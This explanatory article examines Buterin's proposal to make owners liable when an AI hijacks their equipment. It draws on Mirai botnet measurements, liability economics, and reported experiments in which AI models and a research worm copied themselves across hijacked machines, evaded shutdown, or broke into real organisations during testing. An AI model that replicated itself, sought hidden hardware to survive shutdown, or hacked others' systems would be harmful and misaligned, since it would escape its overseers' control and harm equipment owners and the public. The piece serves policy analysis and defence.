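# Liability for owners of hijacked equipment as an incentive to harden infrastructure against AI

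## The proposal and the argument for it

Liability for owners of hijacked equipment is a proposed legal rule for limiting the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) could do by breaking into other people's machines. If an AI took over a company's servers or a household's router and used them to cause a catastrophe, the owner would have to pay for the damage. The main aim is to give owners a reason to secure their equipment in advance. The idea comes from *d/acc: one year later*, an essay that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published on 5 January 2025. He suggested that the "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over" should be liable if the takeover, by hacking for example, was part of "some catastrophically harmful action". He wrote that this would create "a very broad incentive" to secure the world's infrastructure, especially in computing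 and biology.

D/acc stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Its supporters want technology to advance quickly, and technologies that protect people to advance fastest, without relying on a powerful central authority for protection.

Hijacked equipment is any device or system that a person or AI controls without the owner's permission. Hardening means making equipment more difficult to take over, for example by installing updates, setting strong passwords, separating networks or replacing old devices. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it.

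### Why Buterin chose owners

Buterin began the d/acc programme with *My techno-optimism* (2023), which argued that the direction of technical progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not by itself lead to the right direction. The reply he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said defensive technology might be enough if the world had fifty years, but human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work down. In response, Buterin asked which regulation he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

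He wanted to avoid central control as well as catastrophe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. He also took seriously the fear that an organisation powerful enough to prevent that outcome would become a totalitarian world government. Liability suits someone with both worries because it needs no licensing body. Courts act after a harm, but the threat of a lawsuit gives owners a reason to take precautions beforehand.

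Buterin also favored liability because it does not depend on guesses about how AI will develop. He contrasted it with SB-1047, a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, he noted, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model for about $6 million, and developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. A rule that makes people pay for the harm they cause has no such threshold. Buterin conceded that liability does nothing about militaries, which he thought were the most likely source of an AI disaster.

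Buterin then considered whom a court might hold liable. He started with users because they decide what the AI does, and a user who fears a lawsuit will prefer tools that respond to human intent over systems that run on their own. But users may be poor or anonymous, which would leave nobody to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thought critics overstated this problem, because the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to sue and developers would build for that customer. He still accepted that the law must reach someone in the chain with the resources to take proper care, such as deployers, who offer AI as a service, or developers, who build it. He added the owners of hijacked equipment, whom he called "more guaranteed to be well-resourced" and thought earlier discussions had neglected.

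The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* starts from a similar idea but places liability on a different party. It argues that regulation works best when the law holds the single party most able to prevent a harm fully responsible for it, regardless of fault, and it identifies that party as whoever deploys the AI. The principle that the best preventer should be liable therefore doesn't by itself make the owner of a hijacked machine liable. The case for owner liability also needs the claim that the owner is the party most able to prevent the harm.

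Owner liability also fits awkwardly with a principle that Buterin states a few lines earlier. He likens liability for deployers and developers to a "tax" on control, meaning that people who keep control over what they build should accept obligations in return. The owner of a hijacked machine has lost control of it by the time the harm occurs. If control justifies the duty, it has to be the control the owner had earlier, when they could still have installed the update or unplugged the device. That reading is more natural for a data centre with a security team than for someone who bought a camera and never knew that it had a password.

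Buterin called liability and his other strategy, a mechanism for pausing industrial AI hardware, "temporary stopgaps". He also warned against putting liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit from working without fear of lawsuits.

### What the rule leaves open

Buterin's passage on owners runs to three sentences, and anyone drafting a statute from it would have to settle four things.

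The rule covers an *owner or operator*, but it can be unclear who that is. An internet provider often owns the router in a customer's home and sends it updates, while the customer chooses the wireless password and decides whether to leave the router on, so either could be called the operator. In cloud computing, the cloud company owns the physical server and maintains the software that divides it among customers, while a tenant renting part of it runs its own operating system. An AI that got in through the tenant's weak password would be using the cloud company's hardware. A court could look to legal title, physical possession, or the power to fix the weakness the attacker used, and it would often identify a different party depending on the test.

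It is unclear what counts as *takeover by an AI*. If a criminal directs an AI to break into ten thousand cameras, the AI does the hacking but a human chose the goal, and Buterin's wording may or may not cover this. The distinction hardly matters for how owners protect their equipment, because the same updates and passwords keep out both kinds of intruder, but it matters a good deal for the strength of the incentive. A rule confined to AI acting alone would rarely apply, while a rule covering every criminal with an AI tool would come close to general liability for hacked computers. It is also unclear whether an AI "takes over" a server when it rents one with stolen money.

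*Catastrophic harm* needs a threshold, in deaths or in money, and Buterin gives none. If the threshold were high, owners would be hardening their equipment against a kind of lawsuit that nobody has brought, over an event that has not yet happened. A low threshold would give them more frequent reminders of their liability, but it would also expose them to claims over ordinary outages.

Finally, the *duty to pay* could take several forms. Buterin does not say whether a careful owner would still be liable or whether, if many owners were liable, each would owe the whole loss or only a share.

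A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim damages. Most accident claims rest on negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful he was. American courts have long applied it to people who blast with explosives. If an AI took control of the servers at two hospitals, one of which had installed every update while the other had ignored them for two years, normally only the second would pay under negligence, but both would pay under strict liability. Strict liability spares courts from deciding what a reasonable owner of a smart doorbell does about its software, and it gives people a reason to disconnect devices they do not need. However, it also makes owners pay for harm they could not have prevented.

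### Mirai

Large-scale hijacking already happens without AI. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that someone controls as one network, commonly to carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it fails. The best-known botnet of household devices is Mirai, which appeared in August 2016.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) uses seven months of network measurements to reconstruct how the botnet worked. An infected device probed random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and insecure protocol. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If a pair worked, the device sent it to a server that the attackers ran, and a separate program then logged in and installed the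 malware. The newly infected device began scanning for others while it waited for orders to attack.

This crude method infected 64,500 devices in the first 20 hours. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November 2016, and shrank to about 100,000 by late February. Its operators hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second. They also attacked Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to the websites they asked for, and the French hosting company OVH, which reported attacks above one terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In all, Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks.

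The machines doing this were mostly security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. Most scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second. The researchers call this an underestimate, but it still suggests weak hardware on slow connections. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 percent of the infections.

### The four premises

Mirai shows that somebody can turn a mass of neglected devices into a weapon. Buterin's proposal needs more than that, and the argument for it comes to four premises:

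1. A harmful AI would depend on machines that it takes over.
2. Owners can prevent takeovers more cheaply than anyone else can.
3. Courts can trace the harm to particular owners and divide it among them.
4. The prospect of paying would change what owners do.

All four conditions have to hold, at least roughly, for the same class of equipment. If the first fails, the rule doesn't affect the dangerous AI. If the second fails, the wrong party pays, and if the third fails, nobody pays. If the fourth fails, the rule might compensate some victims but wouldn't lead to any hardening. The conditions could well hold for data centres and fail for cameras.

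Buterin's list of ways an AI might take over the world gives some support to the idea that a harmful AI would depend on hijacked machines. He says it could hack computers, create a super-plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Hacking involves hijacked equipment directly. Creating a plague might too, if the AI got control of laboratory machines, which is presumably why he mentions biological infrastructure. Persuasion need not involve hijacked equipment. An AI might also do its damage from computers that its developer runs or that it has rented. Much of the argument therefore depends on how far a rogue AI would need to copy itself onto other people's machines, which researchers have begun to test.

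Buterin has become more definite about prevention since he made the proposal. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that in September 2026 he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring" once people organise themselves properly, arguing that AI will be able to prove mathematically that a program is secure. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that a month later he wrote that the world needs as much time as it can get to strengthen its systems, review old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a whole camp in the AI debate that shares this concern and expects "massive cybersecurity" challenges for which infrastructure will need much more time. But proving programs secure and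 reviewing old code are jobs for the people who write software, so his optimism supports the view that someone can stop takeovers much more than the view that device owners can.

Mirai supports the same conclusion. An owner who replaced a factory password might have kept the malware out with little effort. But manufacturers had chosen those passwords, and the steepest declines in infection were concentrated in particular networks. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the number of bots on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent between September 2016 and February 2017, which they took as a sign that certain network operators had intervened. When a variant of Mirai spread through a flaw in home routers, they thought the best explanation for its decline was that Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers, without hundreds of thousands of owners having to do anything.

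The same evidence suggests that tracing harm to owners would be difficult. Over the seven months, the researchers saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million internet addresses, though the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices scanning at once. Providers reassign addresses to their customers, so one camera can appear under many addresses, and identifying a device from a logged address requires the provider's records. Mirai also deleted its installation file and vanished when the device restarted, so an owner who switched the camera off and on again would have unintentionally destroyed evidence of the infection.

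The strongest argument for the proposal is that it gives owners an incentive to secure their equipment. The Mirai botnet's attacks harmed Krebs, OVH, Dyn and the people who relied on them, while the owners of the hijacked cameras lost almost nothing and may never have noticed. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those whose conduct causes it an externality, and the standard remedy is to make the responsible party pay for it. Without liability, the cameras' owners had little reason to secure them. But the remedy depends on owners knowing about the risk and having something to lose, and some are too poor to pay a large award.

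That last difficulty is central to the proposal, because Buterin turned to equipment owners in search of people who could pay. Cloud companies, hospitals and gene-synthesis laboratories fit that description, but households in Colombia with a video recorder do not, and Mirai ran mostly on equipment of that kind. For the Dyn attack, the researchers had a list of 107,500 addresses. If the loss had been $10 million (an invented figure), equal shares would have come to about $93 per address, before the legal costs of identifying the people behind them.

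Buterin's answer to the worry about penniless users of AI is that the average customer has enough money to be worth suing, so developers would make safer products for fear of losing that customer. This does not carry over easily to hijacked equipment, because the average buyer of a cheap camera is a household, which may not be worth suing. Households' fear of a lawsuit might still push manufacturers to improve, but only if buyers knew of the risk and could tell a secure camera from an insecure one in the shop. A legislature could confine the duty to firms above a certain size, or to data centres and laboratories, so that defendants would be able to pay. But the incentive would then no longer be "very broad", and it would not cover the cameras and routers that made up most of Mirai.

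## What hijacked machines would give a rogue AI

The people who ran the Mirai botnet mainly wanted the internet connections of the cameras they hijacked. A rogue AI could gain more from a hijacked machine: computing power to run on, access to the machine's networks, and cover for its traffic. The first premise, that a harmful AI would depend on machines it takes over, holds only if the AI would need these things and could not easily get them elsewhere.

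An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Running a capable model normally takes one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used in AI data centres. If an AI copied its weights to a hijacked server with a suitable GPU, it could keep running after its developer shut down the original, and the server's owner would pay for the electricity.

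The systems a hijacked machine can reach matter because many systems accept connections only from machines they already trust. A hospital might close its patient records to the internet but leave them open to the computers in its billing office, so an intruder who controls a billing computer is much closer to the records. The hijacked machine doesn't have to be powerful, and even a printer on the same network might be enough.

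Hijacked machines hide the source of an attack, because traffic sent through a home router appears to come from the household that owns it. A company can block an attacker's rented server or complain to the cloud provider, but if it blocks several hundred thousand household addresses, it also shuts out its own customers. Investigators who follow the traffic will reach the owner first, and under Buterin's proposal the owner would be a defendant.

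### Why many copies have no off switch

A developer can shut down a model that runs on the developer's own servers. An ordinary botnet also has a central weak point. Seizing Mirai's command servers, for example, could have stopped its attacks even if the cameras stayed infected. A network of AI copies that each ran on hijacked hardware would have no such centre. Cleaning one machine would leave the others running, and they could break into it again if its owner had not fixed the security flaw.

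*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues on a team led from the University of Toronto, describes a prototype worm that runs its language model on the machines it hijacks. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. When this one takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. On a weaker machine it installs only the agent, the program that plans and carries out attacks, and the agent sends its queries to a hijacked GPU machine. If that machine goes offline, the agent switches to another. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so no company can cut off the worm's access to it.

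The copies on printers and cameras cannot plan anything unless a GPU machine responds to their requests, so disconnecting every hijacked GPU machine would leave the rest idle. The researchers' claim that disabling any subset of the hijacked machines would not neutralise the worm therefore seems slightly too strong. Disconnecting the GPU machines might take an afternoon inside one company, but across the internet defenders would first have to find them all. Either way, the owners of GPU machines have much more influence over whether such a worm survives than the owners of printers do.

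### Copying across an office network

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help. On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. It reached half of the network in about five days. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

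The worm relied on publicly known flaws, misconfigured services, and weak or reused passwords, all of which hardening is meant to remove. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, which leaves owners less time to react. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. An owner who installs updates monthly might have escaped WannaCry and still be too slow for a worm that acts within days of an announcement.

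The test network was easier for the worm to attack than a real company's would be. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, the network had no internal barriers, and no security software tried to stop the worm. The worm also began with help from GPU machines outside the network, which the researchers assumed it had already hijacked. They acknowledge that they made vulnerable machines artificially common, and their paper was still under peer review when they released it. The result is good evidence that a model small enough for a single GPU can choose and carry out different break-ins on different machines, but it doesn't show how far the worm would get in a network with competent defenders.

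The defences Guan and colleagues recommend mostly concern the network. They suggest isolating parts of it from one another, checking every connection, even those from inside, and using agents like theirs to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker does. Their agent rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt, and they concluded that any safeguard on a machine the agent controls is unreliable. The measures they recommend suit an organisation with technical staff. A household can change a password, but it is unlikely to divide its network into zones.

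Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a related test in May 2026. According to Euronews (2026), its researchers planted security flaws in computers and told several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Alibaba's Qwen to find the flaws and copy themselves to another machine. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the successful models copied both their weights and their harness, the software that lets a model act on a computer. Success rates rose within a year from 6 to 81 percent in one comparison and from 0 to 33 percent in another, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

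Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Futurism, compared test environments of this kind to "soft jelly". He also thought the models would be easy to notice, because they would have to send 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim. Live Science quotes another sceptic, Watkins, who thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly spread because it needs so much hardware. He worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

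The objection that AI models are too large to run on hijacked machines is strong for the largest models, because few machines could hold one and the owners of those machines tend to monitor them. It is much weaker for the Toronto worm, which used a model that fits on a single GPU. For now, an AI that spread widely would probably be smaller and less capable than the models people fear most.

Because the Palisade researchers told the models to replicate and the Toronto team built its worm to do so, neither experiment tests whether an AI would copy itself unasked. In an Anthropic experiment that SecurityWeek covered in August 2026, agents with conflicting tasks released self-replicating malware against one another. The agents were in a simulation, but the result hints that an AI could use replication to accomplish some other task.

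### Running on household devices

The Toronto worm needs GPUs, and the cameras, recorders and routers that made up Mirai have none. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI could do without GPUs. Both work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

In one experiment, researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The boxes, worth about $825 in total, produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. Although this is very slow, an AI that nobody could switch off might not need to be fast.

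The arrangement would be fragile outside a laboratory, because unplugging one box would stop the copy unless another box held the same layers. A copy spread over boxes in different homes would probably also run even more slowly, since each token has to pass through every box in turn. It would also be an odd case for owner liability, because none of the fifteen households' machines could have run the model alone.

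Zhou and Freeman tested copying separately, on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman call this result an upper bound on real-world success because the imitation devices had an open port that required no login. GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server, which served as a central off switch that a true replicator would lack.

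Smaller models did some of the work well. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The one model that can replicate so far is too large to fit on cheap devices.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in this simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". These would still take days to double in number. Reuters put the forecast more strongly in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, reporting that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Matching a score in a test without logins is easier than spreading through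 real homes.

According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Michael Bailey, a co-author of the Mirai study, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but thinks they will change the economics of attack more than they add new kinds of harm. He pointed out that Mirai already ran on many sorts of device, but a person had to adapt the malware to each new type of chip. AI could take over that work, although Bailey did not think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have expected serious cause for worry around the summer of 2027.

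Kurtzer is right that the test involved no real hacking, but breaking into cheap devices is the step that least needs proof. Mirai did it by guessing passwords, and a later botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If each copy of the model that Zhou and Freeman used were spread across fifteen boxes, two million boxes could in principle hold about 130,000 copies. It is still uncertain whether a model of that size can manage the whole process unaided, but small models are improving, so it would be unwise to count on them failing for long.

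### Break-ins during safety tests

AI models have already broken into real organisations, though so far only during their developers' own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that days later Anthropic announced three incidents of its own, which it had found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Common Dreams names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research system, and notes that Anthropic did not identify the organisations.

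The models could reach real systems because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic says it had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, and that the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released products, as is usual in such tests. It has brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic also mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

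These cases partly support the first premise. The models got into other people's systems, so hijacked equipment extended their reach. But they presumably kept running on their developers' computers, and the developers could stop them. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would also need somewhere to run.

Buterin's rule would not have made the organisations that were broken into pay, because none of the reported incidents was a catastrophe. If one of the models had used a victim's servers to shut down a power grid, however, the victim would have owed damages under the rule. Leaving aside how negligence law would treat an intruder that is not a person, the argument for this result is that better security might have kept the model out.

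The result still looks wrong, because the organisation that ran the faulty test seems far more responsible than the one it accidentally attacked. Anthropic and its partner could have prevented all three break-ins by disconnecting one test environment, whereas each victim could have protected only itself. But Buterin would also make developers and deployers liable, so the people harmed could sue Anthropic as well as the owner of the servers. Owner liability would matter more when there is no developer to sue, for example if someone downloaded an open-weight model and released it anonymously. The owner might then be the only defendant anyone could find, so the rule would help the people harmed but be hard on the owner.

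Making victims liable for a share of a catastrophe's damage would also give them a reason to keep quiet about break-ins they discover before anyone else does. Anthropic, for example, discovered its incidents by searching its own records.

### How much hardening stops the spread

If an AI did spread by copying itself, the effect of hardening would depend on a threshold, as the effect of vaccination does. Suppose each copy would take over an average of R0 new machines if every machine it tried were vulnerable. If only a share v of machines are vulnerable, each copy produces an average of R0 × v new copies, and the spread dies out only if R0 × v is below 1.

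Suppose, purely for illustration, that R0 is 5 and v is 0.4. Each copy then makes two more, so the number of new copies doubles every generation and reaches 1,000 after about ten. The table shows what happens if some owners of vulnerable machines harden them.

| Vulnerable owners who harden | Share still vulnerable (v) | New copies per copy | Generations until 1,000 new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
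| None | 0.40 | 2.00 | About 10 |
| A quarter | 0.30 | 1.50 | About 17 |
| A third | 0.27 | 1.33 | About 24 |
| Half | 0.20 | 1.00 | Never |
| Two thirds | 0.13 | 0.67 | Never; the spread dies out |

In general, the spread stops only if the share of vulnerable owners who harden exceeds 1 − 1/(R0 × v), which here is one half. A liability rule that persuaded only a third of them would not stop the spread, but it would slow it. If a generation took three days, which is again an invented figure, the AI would reach a thousand copies in about 72 days instead of about 30. Six extra weeks could help people write a patch or find the copies. An owner who hardens also protects other people's machines, which strengthens the externality argument for liability.

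An adaptive attacker raises v, the share of machines that are vulnerable. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so it can infect only machines with those particular flaws. The Toronto worm could look for whatever weakness a machine had. If three unrelated weaknesses are each present on 40 percent of machines, a worm that can exploit only one of them can infect 40 percent of machines, while a worm that can exploit any of the three can infect 78 percent. With R0 at 5, each copy of the second worm makes about 3.9 more.

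If every owner fixes the same weakness, a worm that depends on it can no longer spread. But 64 percent of machines are still vulnerable to the adaptive worm, and each copy of it makes 3.2 new ones. Stopping it would require about three quarters of the vulnerable owners to fix everything. An owner who has installed one important update may reasonably believe that is enough, but it would not be enough against this kind of attacker.

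The 2026 experiments provide little evidence about the real value of v, because the researchers effectively set it to 1. Every machine in the Toronto network had a weakness, and the imitation devices in Anthropic's test required no login. The experiments do show that an AI can do the copying, which is a reason to take R0 seriously.

The model also simplifies real networks by treating all machines alike, although a hijacked GPU server would be far more useful to a worm than a hijacked doorbell. R0 also varies, because a copy that somebody removes quickly has less time to spread. La Nouvelle Tribune cites evidence from Mirai that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 percent without notification. So a provider could slow the spread even if owners had done nothing in advance.

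### Renting, buying or stealing computing power instead

An AI might not need to hijack anyone's equipment to keep running. It could rent servers with money it had earned or obtained by fraud, or use a stolen cloud account. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers describe a model that copies itself onto household devices as one possibility. They also mention a strong hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that scams people for computing credits.

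Renting may even have been easier than hijacking at first. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks an AI would need to master to replicate itself. The models did well at obtaining computing power from providers but badly at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access. The Toronto and Palisade results suggest that models have since become much better at copying themselves, but don't suggest that renting has become harder.

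An agent may not need to move a model's weights to copy itself. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source program and that query a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files, which is far easier than moving the weights.

One reply is that a cloud company can close the account of an AI that rents computing power, and a company that sells access to a model can refuse to answer an agent's questions. An AI that wanted to survive a determined attempt to shut it down would therefore have a reason to prefer machines whose owners didn't know it was there. This reply depends on providers noticing the AI, which they may not do if it looks like an ordinary customer who pays on time.

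Higher rents for computing power would make stolen hardware more attractive to a rogue AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter AI will make computing power more expensive. Patel estimates that if a single H100, a common AI chip, could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. But this assumes that the AI on the chip does work worth that much, and an AI that could sell its work at that price could also afford the rent.

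The better reply is that hijacked machines supply more than computing power. An AI that rented every chip it needed would still have to get into a hospital's network to damage the hospital. Rented servers also disguise traffic less well than a large number of home connections. The first premise is therefore stronger for machines inside important networks than for machines that would only give an AI somewhere to run.

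Stolen cloud accounts fall between the two cases. A customer whose account the AI uses usually faces a large bill, and so already has some reason to protect the account without any new law. The cloud company owns the physical servers. If renting them with stolen credentials counted as a takeover, which Buterin's wording leaves open, the company would be liable and would have a strong reason to check who its customers were.

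## Who can prevent a hijacking at the lowest cost

Buterin's rule also depends on the second premise, that owners can prevent takeovers more cheaply than anyone else. If a camera's maker could have kept an intruder out for two dollars but its owner would have had to spend ten, a law that relies on the owner wastes eight dollars on every camera. The law fails completely if the owner never learns of the danger.

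### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. The law can do this by placing the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed a test that courts could apply. The judge asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. The judge doesn't have to work out which precautions were worth taking, because the test leaves that decision to the party.

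The least-cost avoider may be different from both the party at fault and the party able to pay. When a thief steals a car and runs someone over, the thief is at fault and an insurer probably has the money, but the carmaker may have been able to prevent the theft most cheaply by fitting an immobiliser. Buterin chose owners largely because he expected them to have money, which is a reason to think victims would collect but little evidence of who can stop a hijacking.

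In the negligence case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a camera has a 2 percent chance of joining an attack in which its share of the damage would be $100. The expected loss is $2, so under Hand's test the owner is not negligent if they don't spend half an hour securing it. If the camera instead has a 1 percent chance of being one of a million devices that help an AI do $10 billion of damage, its share is $10,000 and the expected loss is $100, which justifies the half hour.

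These invented figures support Buterin's focus on catastrophes, but they assume that each owner could prevent an equal share of the damage. Securing one camera prevents much less than that if the attacker has spares. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the 2016 attack on Brian Krebs's website used 24,000 devices, a small part of the Mirai botnet. If some of their owners had set better passwords, the attacker could have rented other cameras. A court might therefore find that one owner's carelessness made no difference.

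In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), the economist Steven Shavell showed why looking for a single best preventer can mislead. Preventing some accidents, such as those between drivers and pedestrians, takes care from several parties at once, and a rule that makes one party pay for everything leaves the others with no reason to be careful. Updating a router likewise requires the maker to write the update and somebody to install it or leave automatic updates on.

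### Why owners do too little

In 2018 four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to estimate how much the owners of hijacked devices lose. In a project called rIoT, they infected household devices with Mirai in a laboratory and measured the extra electricity and internet traffic. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) reports that they could still install the malware on only two of the devices they bought, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder, and that they had to exploit another flaw to get into the camera. The infected recorder used less than 1 percent more electricity, and the infected camera used more than 13 percent more on a wired connection. In half an hour the recorder sent 3 megabytes of extra traffic and the camera more than 6.

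The researchers then applied their cost model to the 77-hour attack on Krebs. They estimated that it cost the owners of the 24,000 devices $323,973.75 in total, or about $13.50 each, almost all of it for bandwidth. Osborne, in *Mirai DDoS attack against KrebsOnSecurity cost device owners $300,000*, gives hourly costs of $0.42 for power and $4,207.03 for bandwidth. These fit the published total only if they cover the whole botnet, so the electricity for all 24,000 devices came to about $32.

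The bandwidth figure is the weak part of the estimate, because most households pay a flat monthly fee. The researchers conceded to Krebs that the cost might never appear on a customer's bill, and Krebs suspected that $13.50 was too high. Two devices are also a small sample. But if the true figure is lower, owners had even less reason to care. Akamai, which had been defending Krebs's site for free, estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Even $2 million would come to $83 per device, about six times the high estimate of its owner's loss.

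Owners impose costs on strangers, and they also depend on one another's security, which further weakens their motive to protect their equipment. The economist Hal Varian analysed this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), where free riding means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. Varian showed that if security depends on everybody's total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work and the others free ride. If it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of security for everyone. Defending websites against a botnet resembles the total-effort case, since each secured camera makes the botnet slightly smaller. An office network is closer to the weakest-link case, because an intruder can get in through one neglected printer.

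*Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, describes a related problem among airlines. An airline that screens every bag it accepts can still lose a plane to a bomb in luggage transferred from an airline that does not. Precautions are worth less to an owner who is more exposed to other people's carelessness.

Suppose that two firms share a network. A firm that takes no precautions has a 10 percent chance of a direct break-in. If the other firm is careless, there is also a 50 percent chance that an intruder gets in through that firm, which precautions do not prevent. A break-in costs a firm $100,000, and precautions cost $7,000. If the other firm is secure, precautions save a firm $10,000 on average. If the other firm is careless, they reduce the total chance of a break-in only from 55 percent to 50 percent, which is worth $5,000. Each firm will therefore pay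 for precautions only if it expects the other to, so both can remain unprotected even though both would be better off if they both paid.

Owner liability could lead both firms to take precautions. If each firm also owed more than $40,000 to outsiders after a break-in, its total loss would exceed $140,000, and precautions would be worth more than $7,000 to it even if the other firm took none. This is a better argument for Buterin's rule than the claim that polluters should pay, because the rule could persuade both firms by assuring each that the other has a reason to act. The argument assumes that the firms have a rough idea of these probabilities, which households do not.

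### Five parties who could act

An owner is one of five parties that could prevent a hijacking. The table compares them on what they know, what prevention would cost them, how much control they have after the sale, and whether they could pay damages.

| Party | Information | Cost per device | Control after sale | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Little in a household, often a lot in a data centre | Some time, or the price of a replacement | Complete | Low for households, high for large firms |
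| Maker | Knows the software and the factory passwords | Low across a large production run | Good if the device accepts updates, otherwise none | Varies, and some are abroad or bankrupt |
| Retailer or importer | Knows what the maker discloses or a test reveals | Low, since one check covers a whole product | Almost none | Usually high |
| Internet provider | Sees suspicious traffic, but often not which device sent it | Low for monitoring, high for helping customers | Can slow or cut the connection | Usually high |
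| Attacker | Knows most about the attack | Nothing, since he has only to refrain | Complete while the hijacking lasts | Usually low, and hard to find |

The attacker can prevent a hijacking at the lowest cost, and if courts could reliably hold attackers accountable, there would be little need to consider anyone else. A rogue AI is even harder to hold accountable because it has no assets, cannot be imprisoned, and may have no developer to sue in its place.

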